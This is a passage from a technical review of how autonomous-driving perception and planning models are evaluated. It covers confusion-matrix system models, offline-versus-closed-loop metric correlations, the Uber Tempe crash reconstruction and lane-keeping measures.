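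They also found a case where the model misclassified a car only 4.9 metres away. The error had no effect on the outcome because the system relies on radar at that distance. On a labelled test set, this error would count as much as the misclassification that caused a crash.

The second case study had no radar as a backup. A simulated car braked only when a network recognised a cow on the road. The network was 95% accurate on its validation images, but the car hit the cow in most simulations that used the misclassified images the researchers had found.

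The method depends on a link between pictures and physical situations, such as which picture shows an obstacle at 40 metres. In the first study, a person defined this link by hand, and the pictures varied only in brightness and in the position of one car on a desert road. The search can find crashes, but finding none would not prove the system safe. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) extends the search to sequences of images that take a taxiing aircraft 10 metres or more from the centre line and off the runway, not just images that the network misreads.

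### Putting error rates into a model of the vehicle

A list of crashes doesn't show how often they would occur. Researchers can estimate this by putting the confusion matrix, a table of how often each true category receives each label, into a model of the vehicle. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) demonstrates this with a small example. A car drives along a road of 65 cells towards a piece of sidewalk next to cell 57. At each step, perception labels the sidewalk "pedestrian", "object" or "empty", and the car can change its speed by one cell per step. The car must stop at cell 56 if there is a pedestrian, and must not stop there otherwise.

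The label determines what the controller does, so the confusion matrix gives the probability of each next position and speed. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. Standard software then calculates how likely the car is to meet each requirement.

In the main example, perception labels a pedestrian correctly 10 times in 15, as an object twice and as empty three times. A car that starts at speed 10 needs 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells to stop, which is all the road it has, so it must slow down at every step. For the first nine steps either "pedestrian" or "object" will do, but the last one requires "pedestrian". The probability of stopping is therefore

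(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.09

Perception is right two times in three, but the car stops for the pedestrian in only 9% of runs (the paper prints 0.895, with the decimal point misplaced). Slower cars do better because they have more chances to recover from a wrong label.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the errors at successive steps are independent. Suppose instead that the sidewalk keeps one label for the whole approach. The car then stops whenever that label is "pedestrian", which happens in 67% of runs. Persistent errors make failure less likely here, although they made it far more likely in the tracker example. A tester who doesn't know how long errors last therefore can't treat either independence or persistence as the safe assumption.

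Badithela and colleagues also varied precision and recall. With higher recall and lower precision, the car was more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also to stop when none was there. They conclude that maximizing either measure cannot satisfy all the requirements at once, even though designers of safety-critical systems usually favour recall. Their scene is static, so the pedestrian never steps into the road.

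Păsăreanu and colleagues applied the same idea to TaxiNet. They replaced the camera and the network with confusion matrices for position and heading, and defined failure as being more than 8 metres from the centre line or turned more than 35 degrees away from it. Multiplying the probabilities in their published model shows how an error moves through the loop. An aeroplane on the centre line and pointing straight ahead has a 27% chance of a needless right turn at the first step. At the next step, the controller has a 76% chance of correcting the error by turning left, a 20% chance of going straight on, which takes the aeroplane further right, and a 4% chance of turning right again, which breaks the heading limit. About 1% of runs therefore fail in this way within two steps.

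They then added a guard that checks the network's internal values for patterns associated with large errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it stops trying after a set number of consecutive failures (ten in the published model). About 82% of images passed. On these, accuracy rose from 62% to 66% for position and from 70% to 76% for heading, and the calculated probabilities of both kinds of failure fell.

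The calculation assumes that the images are independent samples from conditions that never change. Under that assumption, ten failed checks in a row have a probability of about 3 in 100 million. But if low sun makes one image fail the check, the next nine will probably fail too. The error rates are also estimates from a limited number of images. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals to account for this, but within their two-hour time limit they could do so only for runs of four steps.

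### Scoring perception by its effect on the plan

Another option is to keep testing perception on recordings but to weight each mistake by its consequences. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a planner to predict where a human driver would go next. They run it twice on each scene, once with the labelled objects and once with the objects the detector found. The score is the difference between the two predictions, added up over future moments t:

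score = Σ D(pₜ with labelled objects ‖ pₜ with detected objects)

Here pₜ is the predicted distribution of the car's position at time t, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Missing a parked car far behind the ego vehicle barely changes the plan, so it adds almost nothing to the score, while missing a car directly ahead adds a lot. When this score and standard detection measures gave conflicting results for a scene, people agreed with the new score 79% of the time.

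The test mainly assumes that the trained planner reacts as the real car's planner would. It measures how much the plan changes, not how dangerous the change is, so a needless stop on an empty road can score as badly as a failure to brake. The test is also open-loop, so it can't show whether the car would have recovered a moment later.

In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso and colleagues (2022) estimate how much a given perception error in each situation raises the risk of a bad later outcome when the system runs in closed loop. They use this estimate to train the network to avoid the errors that raise risk most, and they generate extra training data for the riskiest situations. In a simulated system that uses a camera to avoid other aircraft, this reduced the risk of collision by 37% compared with a baseline. The estimate's accuracy depends on the simulated encounters and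 the assumed pattern of later perception errors.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the driving software had recorded:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
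|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

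The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system tracked her until the crash. It would have passed a test that measured only whether it detected an object at her position. But its labels were wrong throughout, because it never classified her as a pedestrian.

The wrong labels caused harm through the tracking software, which stopped using an object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever the label changed. The software treated an object labelled "other" as standing still, and it could assume that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. The system had measured a series of positions that led across the road, but it ignored the earlier ones each time the label changed. A steady label would have kept them in use. It is less clear that a steady "bicycle" label would have led to the right prediction, because the assumption that bicycles follow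 their lane would still have applied.

Even with a correct label, the system might not have predicted the pedestrian's path, because it had no built-in expectation that pedestrians cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from her measured movement, and only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes the failure to predict her path to the combination of the wrong labels, the discarded tracking history and the missing expectation.

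A separate problem was that the software limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. By a rough calculation, a car traveling at 44.6 mph (72 km/h) with those limits has to start braking about 2.1 seconds before it would reach an obstacle to stop in time. With 2.5 seconds left, the label "bicycle" was wrong, but the car could still have stopped if the software had predicted the right path.

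The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By design, it then suppressed braking for one second to allow time to check for a false alarm or for the operator to take over. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about a second before impact. After the one-second delay, the system did not brake hard, because it was designed to do so only if that would prevent the collision. It sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

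Even if the car had braked immediately at 1.2 seconds, the limit on how fast braking could build up meant it would still have hit at roughly 35 mph. Uber later raised that limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. Neither figure depends on the classifier's accuracy.

The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had fitted its own emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's system drove. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors, and found that with its braking on, the car would have avoided the collision in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber also ran a simulation, using its software from September 2018. The software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the collision would have occurred and braked in time. By then Uber had changed the tracking, the expectations about pedestrians and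 the emergency braking, so the result doesn't show which change would have been sufficient.

The methods for linking model errors to driving failures would have been hard to apply to the Uber crash. A confusion matrix is the same whether wrong labels alternate or come in long runs, so a model like that of Badithela and colleagues would have to include the tracker's memory to reproduce the crash. Dreossi and colleagues use an always-wrong classifier as the worst case, but a classifier that labeled the pedestrian "vehicle" in every frame would have preserved the tracking history and might have done less harm than one that kept changing its label. The score of Philion and colleagues depends on which planner the tester uses. A planner trained on human driving would probably brake for a woman walking across the road, so the wrong labels would get a high score, which is bad. With Uber's own software,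 correcting the label in a single frame might hardly have changed the plan, which would have made the score low.

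## How well model errors predict driving failures

The NTSB started from one crash and traced it back to errors inside the driving software. Developers would like to start from a model's prediction error on recordings and predict how well the car will drive, because testing a model on recordings costs far less than testing a whole vehicle.

To find out whether it does, researchers measure a set of models, or a set of test runs, in both ways and calculate the correlation between the results. A correlation of 1 or −1 means that the two measurements rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. (Larger errors should go with worse driving, so most of these correlations are negative, but papers usually leave out the minus sign.) For a sense of scale, pick two models at random. If both measurements follow a bell curve, the probability that the model with the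 lower prediction error also drives better is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

where r is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. That gives 50% for a correlation of 0, which is a coin toss, 63% for 0.4, 75% for 0.7 and 86% for 0.9.

### Forty-five networks in a simulator

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) made the first large comparison in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*. They trained 45 steering networks with different amounts of data, network sizes and training methods, then tested each one on 25 trips to set destinations in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The network controlled only the steering, while a program that knew the map and the position of every other road user controlled the throttle and brake.

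Codevilla and colleagues found a correlation of 0.39 between mean squared error and the share of completed trips in a town and weather absent from the training data. They calculated it only for the half of the models with the lowest error. Narrowing the range of errors this way usually lowers a correlation, but it matches the situation of a developer choosing between several good models.

Changing the test data raised the correlation most. The correlation of 0.39 came from a forward-facing camera on a car that an expert program drove well. It rose to 0.54 when the recording included deliberate steering disturbances, and to 0.77 when the recording included two more cameras, turned 30 degrees left and right. The side cameras show the road roughly as it would look from a car that has turned off course, so the network's errors on those images indicate how well it would recover.

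Changing the formula also helped. With the ordinary recording, mean absolute error reached 0.61. Two further measures did slightly better:

- **Quantised classification error** (0.65) sorts the steering angles into left, straight and right, and counts the frames in which the prediction falls into the wrong group.
- **Thresholded relative error** (0.64) counts the frames in which the error exceeds a set fraction of the recorded angle, such as a tenth.

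Neither weighting errors by speed nor adding them up over successive frames helped, even though a car drifts further at higher speed and when its errors all point the same way. The expert kept to 35 km/h except in turns, so speed may have varied too little for the weighting to matter.

Codevilla and colleagues also compared models in 12 groups, where the models in each group differed in one respect, and checked how often the one with the best score drove best. The model with the lowest mean squared error drove best in 6 groups, and the model with the lowest thresholded relative error did so in 10. In one group, a network trained on 5 hours of driving had a lower squared error than one trained on 25 hours, but completed only 60% of its trips, while the other completed 76%. Two other networks had similar prediction errors, yet one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them.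 The clearest difference in their predictions was one large, brief error in a turn, which had little effect on the average over the whole recording.

The driving measures also correlated imperfectly with each other, with a correlation of only 0.44 between the average share of the route that a network covered and the distance it drove between infractions. A model-level measure therefore can't track both closely, so a claim that it tracks "driving quality" has to name the driving measure.

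### Three networks in 90 scenarios

A correlation across models doesn't show whether a model-level test would catch a particular failure. Ul Haq and colleagues compared the two kinds of test run by run. They described each driving scenario by 32 settings for the road, car, weather and surroundings, and generated 90 scenarios that together covered every pair of values. They then tested three public steering networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, on all 90.

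In the model-level test, the simulator recorded images and the correct steering angles for the road, and the network predicted an angle for each image. A run failed if the mean absolute error was 0.1 or more, treated as equivalent to 2.5 degrees. In the system-level test, the network steered the car. A run failed if the car's largest lateral position was 0.7 or more (about one metre) on a scale where 1 stands for 1.5 metres.

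For all three networks, the rank correlation between the two measures, which compares only the order of the runs, was below 0.5. The two verdicts differed in 45.5% of scenarios for Autumn, 63.3% for Chauffeur and 60.0% for Komanda. Nearly all of these disagreements were driving failures that the model-level test had missed:

| Network | Driving failures | Caught by the model-level test | Model-level alarms | Wrong alarms |
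|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 76 of 90 | 36 (47%) | 37 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 72 of 90 | 15 (21%) | 15 | 0 |
| Komanda | 76 of 90 | 23 (30%) | 24 | 1 |

Overall, the model-level test caught 74 of 224 driving failures, about a third, and 2 of its 76 alarms were false. Both false alarms were close to the limits, and Ul Haq and colleagues think the cars would also have failed on a longer road.

The cars failed in 83% of all runs, so even random alarms would have been wrong only about 12 times in 76. The actual count of 2 is still much better than chance. The networks had been trained on real dashboard video, and many of the scenarios put them in simulated fog, rain or snow. Passing the model-level test was a poor predictor of safe driving. Of the 194 runs that passed, 150 (77%) ended in a driving failure, which is barely below the rate for all runs.

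A stricter limit on the prediction error would catch more failures, but a limit of 0.6 degrees would also have failed all three networks in good weather. Their mean errors were about 0.9, 1.4 and 1.0 degrees on the ordinary recording that accompanied their training data. An error of 0.6 degrees is enough for a one-metre drift if the labels give the angle of the front wheels. The low rank correlations don't depend on the limits, although they may be somewhat too low, because every car that strayed 1.5 metres or more got the same value.

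### The search for conditions where the cheap test is enough

Even a test that misses two thirds of all failures would be useful if developers knew where to trust it. Ul Haq and colleagues therefore looked for road and weather conditions under which both tests give the same result. The 32 settings have more than four billion combinations, and a single run can take half an hour, so they first used an algorithm to pick the settings that mattered most for each network. Another algorithm turned the results into if-then rules. They then ran extra scenarios for each rule until they knew its accuracy to within about ten percentage points. The study took more than 700 scenarios and around 350 hours of simulation.

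The best rule for predicting when the two tests would agree was right 71% of the time, and it applied only to Chauffeur on straight roads in paved surroundings. The rules also had little in common. On curved roads, for example, the tests disagreed in 95% of cases for Autumn but agreed in 55% for Chauffeur, whose steering predictions in bends were poor by either test. The tests also agree when a run fails both, so even an accurate rule for predicting agreement would not identify safe conditions. Ul Haq and colleagues concluded that developers cannot use model-level results to cut down on driving tests.

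That conclusion is a little too strong. It rests only on conditions that a developer knows before running either test, and the model-level test result was a better guide than any of them. In 74 of the 76 cases where the model-level test indicated a failure, the driving test did too.

### The reply: look at the last three seconds

*Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2023) argues that the model-level test missed so many failures because of how the experiment measured errors. Stocco and colleagues repeated the original, smaller version of the experiment, which Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues had run with two networks and 50 scenarios for *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019).

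One objection is that the labels did not fit the images the network received just before it left the lane, because the correct angles came from the simulator's autopilot, which stayed in its lane.

The other objection is that an average over a whole run dilutes a brief, large error. Suppose a network is half a degree off for 57 seconds, then ten degrees off for three seconds, and the car leaves the road. The network's mean error over the minute is just under one degree, well within a limit of 2.5.

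Stocco and colleagues tested this on Donkey Car, a small remote-controlled car with a camera, and on a simulated copy of it. The physical track was 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide. They trained new versions of Autumn and Chauffeur for each car and made them fail as follows:

1. Corrupt the camera images during the drive, for example with noise, blur or fog, until the car leaves the track.
2. Take the 63 frames from the three seconds before it left, the "pre-failure window".
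3. For each frame, search the training images from the same part of the track for the most similar one, and use the angle that a human driver chose there as the label.
4. Count a model-level failure if the mean absolute error over the window is 0.1 or more.

They compared 18 failures of each network on each car with 18 cases of normal driving:

| Network and car | Failures caught | False alarms | Agreement |
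|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, simulated | 16 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 34 of 36 |
| Chauffeur, simulated | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 36 of 36 |
| Autumn, physical | 16 of 18 | 4 of 18 | 30 of 36 |
| Chauffeur, physical | 18 of 18 | 5 of 18 | 31 of 36 |

(For the physical Chauffeur, one row of the published table implies 16 failures caught, but its totals and the text imply 18.)

When they instead averaged over entire runs and took the labels from a separate human-driven lap, as in the original method, the test caught only 7 of the 18 simulated failures for Autumn and 9 of 18 for Chauffeur. Measuring this way clearly accounts for many of the misses, but it is less clear whether the averaging or the labels mattered more. The 72 failing runs contained 4,665 images, or about 65 each, which is hardly more than one window. If those were complete runs, the window left out very few images, and most of the improvement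 came from the better labels.

The two groups also explain the failures differently. Ul Haq and colleagues blamed small errors that add up, whereas Stocco and colleagues found large errors right before the car left the track. Both explanations can be true of the same run, because small errors can lead to large ones.

### What the pre-failure window can be used for

A developer can find the pre-failure window only after the car has failed, and the images in it exist only because the network was steering. The method therefore can't replace a driving test, but it is good for diagnosing failures. It can show that a crash followed incorrect steering by the network rather than, say, a slow motor or a flat battery.

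To predict failures, a developer would have to move the three-second window along every recording and raise an alarm whenever the mean error inside it reached the limit. On the physical car, Autumn set off a false alarm in 4 of 18 normal cases. A minute of driving contains 20 separate three-second windows. If false alarms occurred at that rate and independently, the chance of getting through a safe minute without one would be

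(14/18)²⁰ ≈ 0.007

Real errors come in runs, so the true figure would be higher, but a developer would still get alarms from many safe drives. Some of the false alarms had harmless causes. In one, the network began to turn left a few frames before the human driver did. In another, it steered fully to the right in a bend where the human had steered about 10 degrees and stayed in the middle of the road.

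The normal cases are also weak evidence because all 18 for each network came from one clean lap. At its top speed the physical car covers 11 metres in about eight seconds, so if each case lasted three seconds, the cases must have overlapped heavily.

A more serious problem is that every failure involved corrupted images and every normal case involved clean ones, so a test that only detected corruption would have scored just as well. The experiment included no corrupted runs in which the car stayed on the track, and such runs are needed to show whether a model-level test can predict driving failures rather than just detect corruption.

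*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) compares the effects of many kinds of image and lidar disturbance at several strengths, first on the model alone and then with a vehicle in the loop. Results at the two levels were at most moderately associated. For the camera model, none of the five disturbances with the highest squared error were among the five with the highest rate of driving failures. For the lidar model, two of the five were. A developer who used the model-level results to choose which disturbances to test on the vehicle would have missed most of the harmful ones.

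### Weighting errors by the network's uncertainty

Codevilla and colleagues found measures with correlations of about 0.65 in a simple setting. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested whether these results hold in a harder setting. They ran 82 variants of TransFuser, a network that drives from camera images and, in some variants, lidar, on 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. Unlike the earlier networks, these controlled speed as well as steering. The main driving measure was CARLA's driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions.

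Thresholded relative error correlated with the driving score at 0.56, and quantised classification error at only 0.22. Aich and colleagues set the boundary between "straight" and "turning" at half of the steering range, so the classification error does not count mistakes in gentle bends, which may explain part of the difference.

They proposed a new measure, the uncertainty-weighted error, based on the idea that a car is most likely to get into trouble where its network is unsure. To measure uncertainty, they use dropout, which means switching off a random selection of the network's units. They run the network several times on the same frame i with different units switched off, and take the variance of the outputs, uᵢ. The measure is then

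UWE = Σₜ βₜ · mean over i of (uᵢ^γ · Lₜ(i))

Lₜ(i) is an ordinary error on frame i, such as the absolute or squared error. The exponent γ sets how much uncertainty counts, and βₜ sets the share of each kind of error. If γ is 1, a one-degree error on a frame with a variance of 4 counts four times as much as the same error on a frame with a variance of 1.

The last column of this table applies the bell-curve formula to their correlations:

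| Measure | Correlation with driving score | Better driver of two picked |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised classification error | 0.22 | 57% |
| Thresholded relative error | 0.56 | 69% |
| Uncertainty-weighted error, with dropout | 0.69 | 74% |
| Uncertainty-weighted error, with several networks | 0.80 | 80% |

In the last row, the variance comes from the disagreement between separately trained networks, which takes more computation. The best of the older measures was the distance between the predicted and recorded ends of the path, at about 0.61.

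There are two reasons to be cautious about the 0.69 correlation. Aich and colleagues optimised the weights βₜ and don't describe testing the result on a separate set of models, so the new measure may have had an advantage over formulas with nothing to tune. They also created some of the 82 variants by leaving dropout switched on while the network drove. Leaving dropout on makes a network drive worse and its outputs vary more, which could produce a correlation by itself. When they took the uncertainty weights for all variants from one fixed network, the correlation was 0.67 or 0.73, depending on how long that network had trained, which partly answers the second concern.

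On small real vehicles, the results were mixed. Indoors, where the vehicle met traffic lights and mechanical toys crossed its path, uncertainty-weighted error correlated most strongly with every driving measure. On longer routes across a pedestrian plaza, it correlated most strongly with the share of completed routes, but plain mean absolute error correlated more strongly with the driving score. Nobody has yet repeated the comparison with full-sized cars.

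### Plans compared with what a human did

Many newer systems output a planned path for the next few seconds instead of a steering angle. The usual open-loop measure is displacement error, the distance between the planned positions and where the human driver actually went. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared open-loop and closed-loop scores on nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of real traffic. The open-loop score is higher for plans that stay close to the human's path over eight seconds. For the closed-loop score, the planner drives a simulated car for 15 seconds and loses points for collisions, leaving the road or making no progress. All planners get the true positions of the objects around them, so perception errors don't affect the scores.

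| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 92 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules, learned additions | 84 | 92 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.77 without the hybrid, so planners that imitated humans better tended to drive worse. In one scene, IDM, a simple car-following rule more than twenty years old, chose a different lane from the human. It drove safely but got a low open-loop score. PDM-Open planned along the human's lane, but it accumulated errors once it was driving and left the road.

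*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the benchmark, warns that IDM may have an advantage as a planner because the simulated traffic also follows IDM. The effect seems small. When the other cars replayed their recorded paths instead, IDM scored 76 and PlanCNN, the best of the older learned planners, scored 73.

Dauner and colleagues built the hybrid to show how little the open-loop score depends on driving. The simulated car's controller uses only the first two seconds of a plan, and the hybrid lets a learned network adjust PDM-Closed's plan only after that point. The car moves exactly as it does under PDM-Closed, but the open-loop score doubles from 42 to 84. When the network can adjust the first two seconds as well, the open-loop score rises to 87 and the closed-loop score falls to 58.

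A planner can also do well in open loop without looking at the road. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, trained a small network, Ego-MLP, on nuScenes, a widely used set of real recordings. Its only inputs were the car's own motion and a command such as "turn left". They compared it with UniAD and VAD, two leading systems that use cameras:

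| Planner | Mean distance from human path | Collisions | Crossing the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

The planner without cameras does as well as the others on the two standard measures, distance and collisions. One reason is that the car is driving straight ahead in 73.9% of the data, so carrying on is usually correct. VAD seemed to make little use of its cameras. When Li and colleagues replaced all the images with blank ones, VAD could no longer detect anything, but its plans got only slightly worse. They also measured the share of plans that cross the edge of the road, which showed the differences between planners more clearly, but this measure is open-loop too.

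*LaWanle* (2026) reports that UniAD and VAD collided in 89% and 93% of runs in an earlier closed-loop test, where they had to drive and faced a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle. These scenes were far harder than an average stretch of nuScenes, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the collision rates of about a third of a percent. But those low rates didn't predict how badly the models would do in the closed-loop test.

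Newer open-loop measures may be better predictors. NAVSIM, another benchmark based on real recordings, simulates a few seconds of each plan and scores collisions, progress and comfort, although the other road users don't react. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.90 between the NAVSIM scores of eight systems and their closed-loop results on the Bench2Drive benchmark. Progress was the best predictor among the components, with a correlation of 0.83. The collision component's correlation was only 0.45, because nearly all the systems had close to full marks on it.

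With only eight systems, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.5 and nearly 1. A rank correlation of 0.90 can occur even when every system is in the wrong position, for example if first and second place are swapped, third and fourth, and so on. The same study reports a correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and driving and describes the two as uncorrelated, but with so few systems a strong relationship is also possible. Aich and colleagues studied 82 variants of one design and found that NAVSIM's score predicted driving less well than their own measure.

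### Screening, ranking and accepting

A model-level test can save driving tests by identifying runs that will fail anyway. In the study by Ul Haq and colleagues, skipping the 76 runs with an alarm would have saved about 38 of 135 hours of simulation, at half an hour per run, and recorded two failures wrongly. This works because the networks failed so often. The test caught 33% of driving failures and raised an alarm in 2 of the 46 safe runs, or 4.3%. For a car that fails in only one run in a hundred, the same rates would make an alarm correct with a probability of

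(0.01 × 0.33) / (0.01 × 0.33 + 0.99 × 0.043) ≈ 0.07

With a mature system, an alarm is a reason to run that scenario in closed loop first, but it doesn't yet count as a failure. Screening whole planners by displacement error is riskier. A developer who had rejected every nuPlan planner with an open-loop score below 50 would have rejected PDM-Closed, which tied for first place in driving.

Ranking models by a model-level measure is reasonable if the developer has already shown, on similar models, that the measure tracks the driving result of interest. The evidence is stronger for variants of one design than for planners that work in different ways, and stronger when the test data include views from off the usual path. Even at a correlation of 0.69, about one in four comparisons between two random models is wrong, and more are wrong when the models' scores are close. A developer can use the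 ranking to reduce 80 candidates to ten, but still has to run driving tests on those ten.

A good model-level result is not enough to accept a system. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators because they cannot measure recovery from a mistake. A second survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), recommends at least one measure on real recordings and one closed-loop test in which other road users react.

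Ul Haq and colleagues make an exception for a network that only warns the driver, because its outputs don't steer the car and its errors cannot build up. A recording can show whether such a network warns at the right moments. Whether the driver then steers back in time depends on the whole vehicle, so checking that requires a test with somebody driving.

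## Choosing lane-keeping measures and their limits

Ul Haq and colleagues used expert judgement to set their limit on lateral position at about 1.05 metres. Other researchers use different measures, and some of their rules let the car drift more than a metre further before the run fails.

### What each measure detects and misses

Most lane-keeping measures start from lateral position. A tester can take its largest value in a run, its mean, or its spread, usually the standard deviation. Here are all three for some made-up drives of one minute each:

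| Drive | Largest | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.6 m left of centre | 0.6 m | 0.60 m | 0 |
| Swaying smoothly between 0.6 m left and 0.6 m right | 0.6 m | 0.38 m | 0.42 m |
| Centred, apart from one three-second swing out to 1.2 m | 1.2 m | 0.04 m | 0.19 m |

(The mean ignores which side of the centre the car is on. The spread treats left as negative and right as positive.)

The third car is the only one that would put a wheel over the line in a lane of ordinary width, yet it has by far the best mean. The mean detects a car that habitually drives off-centre, but one bad moment hardly changes it. The spread detects weaving, but it is zero for a car that drives steadily along the edge of its lane. The largest value detects the third car's swing, but it depends on a single instant, so one glitch in the position log can fail a run, and a long drive is more likely to produce a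 high value than a short one.

Counting line crossings avoids having to choose a limit in metres. Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella (2021), in *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing*, define a crossing as any wheel touching any lane marking, except during a lane change. A wheel that just touches the marking therefore counts the same as a car that ends up in the next lane. The share of the car's area outside the lane distinguishes these cases, but it is zero whenever the car is fully inside the lane, so it gives no warning before the car crosses.

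Time to line crossing is meant to give that warning. It is the time until a wheel would touch the line if the car kept drifting at its present sideways speed:

time to line crossing = distance from wheel to line / sideways speed

A wheel that is 40 centimetres from the line and drifting towards it at half a metre per second will cross it in 0.8 seconds. A low time to line crossing reveals a dangerous drift even if the car corrects it just in time. But the time is infinite for a car driving exactly parallel to the line, even if it is only one centimetre away.

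Steering measures describe how the car turns its wheels, regardless of its position in the lane. The spread of the steering angle rises when the car weaves, but also when the road winds. The steering reversal rate is the number of times, in a given period, that the steering turns back by more than a set angle, called the gap. If the steering swings back and forth by 2 degrees, the rate includes every swing with a gap of 1 degree and none with a gap of 3 degrees. Jerky steering can be an early sign of trouble while the car is still in its lane, but a car that steers smoothly off the road has a low reversal rate.

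Many of these measures come from research on tired or distracted people. Jahangirova and colleagues surveyed 281 papers on driving quality and found 784 uses of measures, which they merged into 126 distinct ones. The most common combination of a quantity and a statistic was the spread of lateral position, which appeared in 90 papers. In one of the studies they cite, people who had slept badly for three nights took a 30-minute simulated drive, and the researchers used the spread of lateral position and the number of line crossings to see whether morning caffeine helped. By comparing the same kind of drive under two conditions, researchers can find that tired people weave more without deciding how much weaving is too much, so a tester who borrows the measure still has to find a limit.

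### Where the car is at each limit

Limits are easier to compare as positions on the road. Take a lane 3.5 metres wide and a car 1.9 metres wide that stays parallel to the lane, with its wheels flush with its sides. When the car is centred, it has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. If y is its lateral position in metres, the share of the car outside the lane is

share outside = (y − 0.8) / 1.9

for any y between 0.8 and 2.7. The next table applies this to the third drive above, which peaked at 1.2 metres with 21% of the car outside. All the rules except the last are in use somewhere.

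| The run fails when | Lateral position | Drive peaking at 1.2 m |
|---|---|---|
| the car is more than 0.5 m off centre for two seconds | 0.5 m | fails |
| a wheel reaches the line | 0.8 m | fails |
| 10% of the car is outside | 1.0 m | fails |
| it reaches the limit of Ul Haq and colleagues | 1.05 m | fails |
| 15% of the car is outside | 1.1 m | fails |
| 30% of the car is outside | 1.4 m | passes |
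| half of the car is outside | 1.75 m | passes |
| 85% of the car is outside | 2.4 m | passes |
| the whole car is outside | 2.7 m | passes |

(The first verdict is close: the car stays more than half a metre off centre for about 2.2 seconds.)

If an identical car is coming the other way, centred in the next lane, a drift of 1.6 metres is enough for a collision, because the lane centres are 3.5 metres apart and the cars touch when their own centres are 1.9 metres apart. At that point 42% of the drifting car is outside its lane. A rule that allows half the car or more to be outside the lane can therefore pass a run in which the car would have hit oncoming traffic, and the results from an empty simulated road would not show this.

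A limit in metres also fits only one combination of lane and car. In a lane 2.75 metres wide, the same car's wheel reaches the line when the car is about 0.43 metres off centre, and at 1.05 metres a third of the car is outside the lane. A rule based on wheels or area accounts for lane width automatically, which is a good reason to prefer it when test roads vary in width.

The example ignores rotation, which matters in bends and during sharp corrections. If the car is 4.5 metres long and points 10 degrees away from the lane's direction, its front corner reaches the line when its centre is only 0.42 metres off, so lateral position alone would not show that the car has reached the line.

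### Which measures match people's judgement

Jahangirova and colleagues studied which measures correspond to what people regard as good driving. Of the 126 measures, they kept 26 that they could calculate for a single car in the Udacity simulator, which has three closed tracks and no other traffic. They dropped measures that need a target value, including steering reversals. Time to line crossing is also not among the 26.

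DAVE-2, a steering network designed by Nvidia, drove the car. The researchers also recorded driving by deliberately damaged copies of the network to get examples of poor driving. They cut the recordings into clips of 10 to 15 seconds and asked 63 people with driving licences, mostly students and researchers, to rate the driving from 1 (very low) to 5 (excellent). Each questionnaire also included a clip of a car crashing or leaving the road, and the researchers discarded the answers of anyone who rated that clip above 1.

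They then correlated each measure with the average rating of 96 clips. A negative correlation means that people gave lower ratings when the measure was higher:

| Measure | Lake track | Jungle track | Mountain track | All tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean lateral position | −0.75 | −0.43 | −0.69 | −0.64 |
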